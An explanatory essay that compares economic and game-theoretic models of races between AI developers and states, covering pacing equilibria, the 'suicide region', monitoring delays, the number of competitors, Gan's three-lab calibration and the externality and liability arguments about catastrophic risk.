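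In this middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and if either races, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this arrangement works for a wide class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is then sustainable exactly when each firm would always prefer both pacing to both racing.

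The restraint that firms can sustain sometimes differs from the restraint an outsider would want, though. When r + λ is less than α, as in the 3 percent row, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take long turns at risky development, and both do better than they would by pacing.

### Patience and late starts

If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff. It changes the values of pacing and racing, but not the hazard at which those values are equal. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the discount rate matters, because a race gets more dangerous the longer it lasts and patient firms give more weight to the later years.

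Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points with every year of racing. For firms that discount at 10 percent, the effective hazard is 2.2 percent, which is below the lower cutoff, so they race. For firms that discount at 6 percent, the same rising hazard gives an effective hazard of 3.2 percent, and pacing becomes possible.

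Firms can also wait too long to slow down. In the 5 percent row, suppose that both firms are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but they earn no growth during the pause, and the hazard continues because the dangerous systems already exist. If they are more than about 2.3 years of full-speed progress above the threshold, the pause would last more than 4.6 years, and they would rather race, even though both would have kept an agreement made at the start.

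### When shared ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, I. With probability π, the AI does what its makers intended, and the first state gets the AI's value, V, minus any share that goes to the second. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and both states lose D.

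Suppose that I is 10, D is 100 and π is one half, and that the second state gets no share.

1. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5V − 50 − 10.
2. A state that lets its rival deploy first can expect −50, because it suffers the catastrophe too.
3. The expected loss of 50 is in both lines, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever 0.5V is more than 10, which means whenever **V is above 20**.
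4. Deploying has a positive expected value only if 0.5V is more than 60, which means V above 120.

Tan calls the range of V between 20 and 120, where states deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". At a V of 60, for example, a state deploys with an expected payoff of −30 because holding back would give it −50. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the lower edge stays at 20 and the upper edge rises to 220. A greater danger therefore deters no state and widens this region. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

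The algebra is correct, but it compares only two outcomes, and at least one state deploys now in both. If neither deploys, neither suffers the expected loss, and each gets 0. At a V of 60, a state that is confident its rival will wait should therefore wait too. These payoffs form a stag hunt, like those in the August 2026 post on superintelligence, and are compatible with Roussel and colleagues' argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Tan excludes mutual waiting by assumption. Unlike RAND's two-country model, in which the countries decide whether to start a race, Tan's analysis covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

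### Would the rival run the same risk anyway?

The two models differ on what happens after one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe, so restraint only changes who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint leaves the rival alone in front, where it controls the whole hazard. Because the rival has its own profits to lose, it will also slow down if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Each firm can therefore protect itself to some extent by pausing and relying on the other's wish to survive.

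Tan's cancellation also occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racer will be at the frontier either way. So in their version with hidden capabilities, mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard. But in a Nash equilibrium, a firm's plan can include racing even in a position where racing would be against its interest. The cutoffs in the table come from a stricter test, in which a plan must be the best choice from every position, including those the firms never reach. Above 7.5 percent, a plan to race whatever the other firm does fails that test.

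We can illustrate the same disagreement with Tan's numbers. At a V of 60, deploying first is worth −30. Suppose a rival with nobody close behind would take more time over safety, raising its chance of success from 50 to 70 percent. Letting it go first would then also be worth −30. If the rival would be more careful still, waiting is the better choice, and D is again a reason for restraint.

The size of the catastrophe, D, can also give a developer a reason to hurry. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra value of going first to a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, the premium is a tenth of D, or 10. That covers the whole investment cost, so the developer would deploy however little the AI was worth. Such a developer deploys sooner the more it fears a catastrophe. D drops out of the decision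 only if both developers would run exactly the same risk.

The answer therefore depends on whether a developer takes more care once it is no longer under pressure. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cite former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. One wartime project is thin evidence about AI companies, but it bears directly on the step that the two models treat differently.

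Even self-interested caution can fail if the danger outlasts the race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* mostly assumes that the risk ends when development stops, but it also considers a permanent risk. In that case, a firm stops only when the proportional gain in profit from going further is no more than the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate r and the existing hazard. Suppose r is 5 percent and one more step adds a percentage point of permanent yearly risk. A firm that already faces a yearly risk of 5 percent refuses the step unless it raises profits by about 10 percent, while a firm that faces 15 percent needs a gain of only about 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Like Tan's result, it means that a more dangerous world can produce less caution, but here the cause is that the firm has less of a future to protect.

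### Does transparency help?

Anthropic and its rivals can see each other's products but not each other's internal systems. Fudenberg and Koh account for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by assuming that an AI model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a delay of L years. If one firm secretly races while its rival paces at a fraction g of full speed, it builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can react. With a two-year delay and a rival pacing at half speed, that lead equals a year of full-speed progress. If the rival then races at the same top speed, the lead is permanent.

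The higher the hazard, the longer the delay in observing each other that firms can tolerate while still pacing themselves. With the numbers used above, firms can't sustain pacing at a hazard below 2.5 percent, however open they are. At 3 percent they can sustain it only if the delay is under about 1.4 years. At 5 percent they can tolerate a delay of about 8 years, and above 7.5 percent they can tolerate a delay of any length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

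This is the opposite of the best-known result of the 2013 model, where teams that know more about each other's capabilities usually take more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find conditions for both results within one static model. Knowing each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In an example in their 2022 draft, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6 on their scale. At that level, a team wins about 65 percent of the time if its lead is a tenth of what it would give up for full safety, and 95 percent of the time if its lead is half of what it would give up. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which any lead is certain to win.

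Luck changes how the weaker side responds to knowing how far behind it is. When winning depends partly on luck, cutting safety improves a state's chances less, so states that know they are far apart quickly become careful. A state that knows only its own strength can never tell that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks. Emery and colleagues conclude that it is safer for AI developers to share their performance if there are many possible routes to the most powerful AI, but safer to hide it if adding computing power to known methods is enough, because small leads may then be decisive.

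Fudenberg and Koh find openness helpful because they assume that a developer can respond to what it learns. Luck doesn't explain the reversal, since their model has none in the race itself. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rival is and then makes a single, final choice, so a team that finds its rival is close learns only that a small cut in safety might win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns what its rival is doing and can reward restraint with restraint. Emery and colleagues likewise note, as a limit of their own model, that information has a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their behaviour depend on each other's.

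A second assumption concerns whether the race has a finish line. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. Near the end, the same monitoring lets the laggard see that it is about to lose everything, and it may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such final moment, because no single month decides who gets the profits.

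Openness can also backfire when firms doubt that their rivals are rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop. In one example, disaster strikes after one period of racing on average, and stopping is permanent. If both firms are sure that the other is rational, they can tolerate an average delay of 15 periods in detecting that the other has stopped. If each sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, and only much faster detection helps.

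| Average delay in detecting that a rival has stopped | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | rational firms may both stop at once, or may race to disaster |
| 0.6 to 2.3 periods | firms race to disaster in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.6 periods | stopping at once is possible again, and rational firms become less likely to race forever |

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow. It also means a firm loses less by racing until it can verify that the other has stopped. In the middle row, news is fast enough that this second temptation prevents the firms from stopping together, but still too slow for either to risk stopping alone. A modest improvement in monitoring between rivals that distrust each other could therefore do harm, although a large one would help.

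States may also dislike monitoring because it can threaten their security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn where it is and how to disable it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this risk decisive, and argue that arms control is rare because showing compliance requires such transparency. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) leaves this risk out. It models a pause between two parties in which monitoring curbs the temptation to make a secret advance that pays off later, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. The security risk follows from how inspection works and needs no precedent, although the claim that arms control is rare does rest on the historical record.

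The findings also concern different kinds of information, which real monitoring would probably mix. An evaluator inside a laboratory learns both whether the laboratory is keeping to an agreed pace and how capable its best model is. Information about pace sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while information about capability starts the race to the bottom in the 2013 model. An evaluator that reported only whether the laboratory had kept to the agreed pace would reveal less about its capability.

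### What the models still need

None of these papers estimates its inputs. Fudenberg and Koh draw one of their figures with a discount rate of 3, which would be 300 percent a year if a period were a year. They choose such numbers to make the curves easy to see, so the numbers aren't forecasts. The table lists the main quantities needed to apply the models to AI.

| Input | Treatment in the paper | Where evidence could come from |
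|---|---|---|
| Effect of own and rival progress on profit (α, β) | illustrative numbers | AI firms' revenue and market shares after each release |
| Speed of safety progress (g) | illustrative, and outside the firms' control | no agreed unit of measurement |
| Hazard above the threshold (λ) | illustrative | tests of control over current systems, expert judgment |
| Delay before a rival can see progress (L) | left open | dates on which labs finish and release models |
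| Runner-up's share of the prize | Tan assumes it is about zero | the length and value of leads in AI |
| Decisiveness of small leads | left open | how well computing power predicts which lab is ahead |
| Trust in a rival's willingness to stop | left open | statements and past conduct of AI developers |

No number in this list comes from a past race, but precedent did influence the choice of one equation. Emery-Xu and colleagues convert a lead in performance into a chance of winning, using a formula in which the size of the lead matters. One of their reasons is that scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme said a rival's potential to catch up had pushed them to favour performance over safety. Their 2022 draft adds another economist's argument for this type of formula, based on historical examples of conflict. Evidence from AI could replace both historical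 arguments, since researchers can check whether the laboratory with slightly more computing power usually reaches a new capability first.

Tan uses the nuclear standoff only as a contrast, so removing it would not change the equations. To show that developers give up safety for speed, Tan cites the actions of AI companies, including OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team in May 2024. Fudenberg and Koh use an exponential profit formula to keep the mathematics simple, and do not base it on history or AI data.

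The speed of safety progress may be the hardest input to measure, and the result depends heavily on it. In the worked example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs from 2.5 and 7.5 percent to 0.5 and 1.5 percent. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, that change would make pacing the only equilibrium for the same two firms, where before it was racing.

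## Does more competition raise the risk, and by how much?

Adding teams usually made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. Competition also raises the risk in most later models, but in one of them two rivals are more dangerous than ten, and in another competition can make firms wait longer than is good for them. The direction of the effect therefore depends on conditions specified in the models, and its size depends on inputs that nobody has measured, as the most detailed attempt to calculate it shows.

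### More firms with the same resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI brings doom. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

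When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has negative expected value for them. A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. Once somebody reaches AGI, each of n equal firms can expect 80/n − 20, which is negative if there are more than four firms.

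| Firms | Expected payoff once somebody reaches AGI | Gain from winning now (10-year wait) | Gain from winning now (5-year wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | −10 | 65 | 66.7 |

With eight firms, each would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but none can ensure that alone. The expected payoff is 60 for a firm that reaches AGI first and −20 for a firm that loses to a rival, so they all keep going. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether they compete or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles the cancellation in Tan's model, where holding back doesn't protect a state from its rival's catastrophe.

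Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. The last two columns of the table suggest why. They show how much a firm gains by winning today instead of letting the race continue, if firms discount the future at 10 percent a year and the race would last another 10 or 5 years on average. With two firms, being in the race has positive value, and a shorter wait increases that value. A firm therefore gains less by winning today and can put a larger share of its budget into safety. With eight firms, being in the race has negative value, and a shorter wait makes it more negative because the expected loss is discounted less. Each firm therefore gains more by winning today and shifts its budget towards speed.

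A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry of two firms more dangerous and an industry of eight safer. To choose the right policy, a government would need to know whether the AI industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, which depends on how much firms value the prize and how much they fear the catastrophe.

### Whose carelessness matters?

A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached the opposite result about the number of rivals. In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, and α measures how much a stronger AI improves a developer's chance of winning. If any developer exceeds a danger level that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

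A single developer would take no risk, because it would have nobody to beat. The table shows the risk with more developers in Polborn's numerical example, if winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

| Developers | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. But it suffers just as much from a catastrophe however many others suffer too. Extra rivals therefore reduce the benefit of recklessness more than they reduce its cost. (These are the safest equilibria. All developers dropping every restriction is also an equilibrium, since one developer's caution can't help if another is completely reckless.)

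In the 2013 model, by contrast, only the winner's precautions matter, so a team with many rivals will probably never suffer from its own carelessness. The effect of extra competitors thus depends partly on whether a losing developer's AI can also cause the catastrophe. It probably can, since several companies already run powerful systems at the same time. But Polborn also assumes that ten equally careless developers are no more dangerous than two, because they all face the same danger level. If each lab could have an independent accident, adding labs would increase the risk.

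Polborn introduces the problem using the example of the wartime physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere. The results don't depend on that example, and Polborn suggests the same model could describe criminal gangs deciding how violent to be.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI rather than how they build it. Two firms can each release a product now, or test it privately and decide later. A safe product earns 1 per period if its maker has the whole market, and the maker of an unsafe product incurs a liability. If both firms sell at the same time, they split the market and each firm's liability is halved. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period.

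Suppose each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1, and private tests are perfect.

1. A firm that releases now without a rival can expect to lose 0.10 in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). If both release, each loses 0.05.
2. Waiting for the test avoids the loss, so the two firms together do best if both wait.
3. If both products turn out to be safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half the market. Its expected gain is that extra share times the probability that both are safe.
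4. If the gain is above 0.10, each firm releases now whatever the other does. If it is between 0.05 and 0.10, each releases now only if it expects the other to. Below 0.05, both wait.

| Market share kept by the first mover | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | both wait | both wait |
| 70% | both wait | release if the rival does |
| 90% | release if the rival does | both release now |

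Firms are more likely to release early when their technology is similar. If two products share weaknesses, they tend to be safe or unsafe together. A firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a competitor later, which makes an early lead worth more.

The opposite can happen when tests are weak, because firms then learn more from a real release. Suppose the risks are identical, each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, a test catches three quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each has an expected payoff of about 0.07. If one releases now, its expected payoff is 0.04, while its rival, which learns from the release at no cost, can expect 0.16. The firms would earn more in total if one of them went first, but neither wants to do so because it would expect to earn less than if both waited.

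This delay hurts the firms' profits but not necessarily the public. Choi and colleagues show that if a failure would do enough harm to society, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither firm releases early. As the risk rises from a moderate level, firms in the model first release too early, then wait too long, and finally reach a point where they would hold back even without competition.

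The paper bases its case for a first-mover advantage on facts about AI rather than on older industries. It cites user data, AI that speeds up AI research, and the difficulty of switching once an AI agent has learned a customer's habits. None of these facts gives a value for the first mover's market share. The assumption that firms can withdraw unsafe AI also matters a great deal. It may hold for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but if an AI escaped human control, there might be no second period in which anyone could apply the lesson.

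### A race with numbers in it

In Gan's quantitative model of the race, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each also spends 5 percent on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

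A lab slows down only if an extra month makes the race sufficiently safer. Gan measures the safety gain as the reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period, if all three labs take a month longer.

1. Delay costs a lab 0.25 percent a month, because it discounts later profits. A common rule that slows every lab equally has no other cost to them, so it is worth accepting a month that reduces the hazard by at least **0.25 percent**.
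2. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of that hazard, because the other two labs continue as before. It therefore needs three times as large a reduction, or 0.75 percent.
3. It also loses ground in the contest, at a cost of 2.5 percent a month. Multiplying by three again adds 7.5 percent.
4. A racing lab thus accepts a month's delay only if the reduction is at least **8.25 percent**, which is 33 times the threshold for a common rule.

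| | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three labs under a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Two labs racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Four or five labs racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

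The common rule sets the research share at the level that would be best for the three labs together. The 6 percent figure is 5.8 percent before rounding, and it falls to 4.1 percent if the rule also requires every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. Research falls more than 800-fold under the rule, but the takeoff takes only about four times as long because computing power keeps doubling every six months and Gan assumes diminishing returns to using more of it.

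More labs mean more risk in Gan's model, even though its set-up differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues'. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. The table assumes that the total danger at any given research share stays the same as labs are added. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

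### Where the numbers come from

Besides the 18 months and the 75 percent, Gan takes two other inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals the group wrote in about a week in August 2026. In the post, the group imagines what official risk assessors might conclude. It says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the figures "for the sake of example".

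| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk under strict safety rules | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Research share when labs race | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
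| Growth in computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Gan's assumption |
| Fall in later danger from a month of safety research | about 8% | fit to the 40% risk |
| Improvement in odds from a month's lead | about 8% | fit to the 50% research share |

The first row of the results is therefore an input. Gan assumes that labs spending 50 percent on research take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk. He then chooses the strength of the contest that makes 50 percent the labs' best choice. At that speed, a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 8.25 percent. Discounting and the shared danger account for 0.75 percentage points of the threshold, so the contest must account for the other 7.5.

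The calculation assumes how fast labs will race and works out how strong the competition must be for them to do so. It doesn't show that they will race that fast.

The exercise is still useful because it turns a vague belief about racing into a testable claim. If labs race as fast as Gan assumes, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals should win the prize 55 percent of the time, instead of a third. Researchers could compare that figure with how AI companies' market shares respond to technical leads. The risk estimate depends on the result, since a contest half as strong would lower the racing labs' risk from 75 to 49 percent, and one twice as strong would raise it to 81 percent.

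The 69 months and the 5.8 percent are real results, but they depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan infers that rate by treating the 40 percent figure as the effect of a 12-month pause, but in the original example it was the effect of a system of risk assessments that kept the United States ahead of China. The fixed discount rate is another simplification. Tan cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, which would give labs in a dangerous race more reason to hurry.

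### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan's racing labs go faster than the common rule because the prize rewards speed and because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan removes these two causes separately and together.

| | Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Each lab counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize depends on speed** | 75% | 33% |
| **Prize doesn't depend on speed** | 12% | 6% |

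Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the difference to the contest.

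That share falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, so even the claim that the contest is the main cause depends on how high that risk is assumed to be.

The size of the prize also determines how rivals respond when one lab slows down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a small slowdown has that effect only if the prize is worth more than three times the value a lab keeps without it. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals speed up. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. If one lab cuts its research share to the common rule's level, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls to 57 percent, which achieves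 about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound every lab.

### Where the fit fails

For some plausible inputs, no level of competition leads labs to spend 50 percent on research. This happens, for example, when a full-speed takeoff would take less than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month with dangerous AI is riskier, and shortening that period avoids more risk. A lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on research would do better by spending either almost nothing or as much as it can.

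The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month's delay then reduces the hazard by less than 0.75 percent, and labs would go beyond 50 percent even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

Both limits are fairly close to current estimates. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model, with median takeoff times ranging from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers, with median estimates of catastrophic risk between 5 and 10 percent. The surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the risk under one should be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

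A failed fit means only that the assumed behaviour is inconsistent with the other assumptions, so the model can't explain it. Labs might still race. If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, labs in the model spend the maximum of 95 percent on research, with a risk of 77 or 79 percent.

Where the fit works, the risk that competition adds depends mostly on the full-speed risk assumed at the start. Racing adds 69 percentage points over the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 21 points when it is 25 percent. A reader who doubts the assumed risk therefore has no reason to accept the added risk calculated from it.

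### What if labs published everything?

Gan also proves that competing labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so a lab would weigh all of the resulting danger against its own gain from arriving earlier. Immediate publication would therefore remove both forces behind the race without limiting research. The White House Accord leaves both in place in the model because its audits don't affect what a lab gains from speed.

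The proof requires complete and immediate publication. A lab that published its findings months later would keep a head start for those months, and a lab that kept some research private could again gain by racing. Today's open-weight models fall well short of that requirement, since a company can release a model without explaining how to build the next one. Even so, Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the first-mover advantage by supporting open models.

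The proof also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to catch up. The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower rule for the United States, under which labs would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A lab that used this share for capability research would be using its own computing power to produce results that benefit its competitors. The group is less keen on making all American AI research public without an international agreement.

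## Does it follow from theory that developers neglect catastrophic risk?

Gan's common rule leaves out harm to the public, so even a lab with no rivals could go too fast. According to the externality argument, a developer deploys a system if its own gain exceeds the added probability of catastrophe times its own loss. But society should want the system deployed only if the total gain exceeds that probability times everyone's loss.

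Suppose, for illustration, that deploying an AI system earns its developer $5 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the developer $1 trillion and everyone else $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Assume for now that nobody else gains from the system.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | $5 billion | $5 billion |
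| **Loss in a catastrophe** | $1 trillion | $101 trillion |
| **Expected loss at 0.1 points of added risk** | $1 billion | $101 billion |
| **Highest added risk worth taking** | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |

The developer deploys, although society should refuse, and a treaty between rivals would not change that.

### Bearing part of a loss and neglecting the rest

The argument combines two claims. The first, that a developer bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, is nearly true by definition, because a worldwide catastrophe would also harm people outside the company. The second, that the developer gives the rest of the loss little or no weight, is a prediction about behaviour and does not follow from the first.

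In this example, if the developer gave other people's losses only 4 percent of the weight it gives its own, its expected loss would rise to $5 billion and deployment would no longer be worthwhile. A government that counted only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population, would also decide against deployment if the losses fell evenly. When the added risk is smaller, the developer has to give other people's losses more weight before it would refuse. At 0.01 points of added risk, society should still refuse, but the developer would do so only if that weight were at least 49 percent. Neglect therefore matters most for small risks, which are also the easiest to dispute.

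People usually support the behavioural claim with examples from past industries. Tobacco companies denied the dangers of smoking, and banks kept their profits before 2008 while taxpayers covered many of the losses. Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu pointed to oil and gas companies, which have known for decades that their products were changing the climate. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* lists historical experience as the first source of worry about AI, citing leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Freon shows that new technologies can have unforeseen harms, but it is a poor precedent for neglect because nobody knew about the ozone damage when it came into use. The oil companies are a better precedent because they knew about the harm their products were causing.

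Without these cases, the claim that developers neglect catastrophic risk has less support than its familiarity suggests. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers don't bear the risks they create and therefore lack sufficient incentives to reduce them. He calls this externality the core problem of frontier AI policy. He is right about their financial incentives, but concluding that developers neglect the risks also requires either a theory of what they want, such as the economist's assumption that firms maximise profit, or direct evidence of what they do.

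### Would fear of death be enough?

The owner of a chemical plant can avoid its pollution by living upwind, but a developer whose AI kills everyone dies too. This is the best reason to doubt that developers will neglect the risk of extinction the way polluters neglect the harm they do to others.

Developers could neglect catastrophic risk partly because a person's own death is a tiny share of the total loss. Even in Tan's model of two states, where each counts its own ruin in full, both deploy too early for their joint interest because their combined loss would be twice what either would lose alone. The gap between individual and total loss is far wider with 8 billion people. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2023), uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, based on what people accept for running small risks. If 5,000 employees of the developer all valued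 their lives at that amount, 0.1 percentage points of added risk would cost them a combined $50 million, or 1 percent of the company's gain.

However, a few very rich people make the decision, and Jones observes that the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for higher living standards. In one version of his model, extra consumption matters less and less, so that even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today. By that formula, someone who spends more than about $5.7 million a year should refuse a 0.1 percent risk of death for any amount of money. (Billionaires do fly in helicopters, so the formula is probably too strict.)

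So power or fame may tempt them more than money, and most of the people exposed to the risk would get neither.

An executive may also think the risk is much lower than it is. Suppose five developers can each deploy a system that is too dangerous even by their own standards, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of underestimating the risk enough to go ahead. The probability that at least one of them deploys is 67 percent. Even public-spirited developers would produce this result, unless the optimists gave weight to the others' doubts.

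### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

In the example, only the developer gains. If users also received $200 billion of value that the developer could not charge for, the total gain would exceed society's expected loss, and deploying would be the right decision.

Unpriced benefits can also make development too slow. Suppose a system would lose its developer $1 billion, benefit its users by $20 billion and add 0.001 points of risk, an expected loss to society of about $1 billion. Society should want it, but a profit-seeking developer won't build it. So we can't tell from an externality alone whether AI development is too fast, because that depends on whether the unpriced harms or the unpriced benefits are larger.

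Weil replies that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI directly instead of letting every developer impose risks on others without paying for them. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds that safety research is itself a public good. Other companies can use a safety discovery without paying for it, so each company has too little reason to look for one. This is a theoretical reason to expect too little safety research, and it doesn't rely on precedent. But the same reasoning applies to any capability research that leaks to other companies, so it doesn't show that developers neglect safety relative to capability.

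### Why the usual remedies fail at the extreme

The standard remedy for an externality, which economists trace to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, is a tax equal to the harm done to others. In the example, the tax would be $100 billion, and the developer would give up the deployment. If the added risk were 0.001 points instead of 0.1, the right tax would be $1 billion, and the developer would go ahead. The tax authority would have to know which figure was correct, but nobody can measure how much one training run adds to the risk of catastrophe. Weil contrasts this with climate change, where each ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same measurable amount of harm.

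Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can solve such problems themselves if bargaining costs are low and their rights are clear. The developer in the example would give up the deployment for anything over $4 billion, its gain minus its own expected loss. That is about 50 cents from each person alive, and the average person would avoid $12.50 in expected losses. But nobody can negotiate with 8 billion people, and each of them would do best to let the others pay. Future generations, who might lose the most, can't bargain at all. Paying one developer to stop would also encourage others to threaten deployments of their own.

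If courts could make a developer pay for all the harm it caused, it would take that harm into account in advance, but it cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do.

Suppose an AI could help terrorists cause $100 trillion of harm, and the developer would lose nothing unless it was sued. Society should be willing to spend up to $100 billion on a precaution that lowers the probability of this harm from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would spend less, and how much less depends on the legal rule.

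- **Strict liability:** the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The precaution saves it 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, so it will spend up to $1 billion.
- **Negligence:** the developer pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the precaution counts as proper care, taking it removes the whole 0.2 percent risk of paying, so the developer will spend up to $2 billion.

Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does when assets are limited, but in this example both rules achieve very little.

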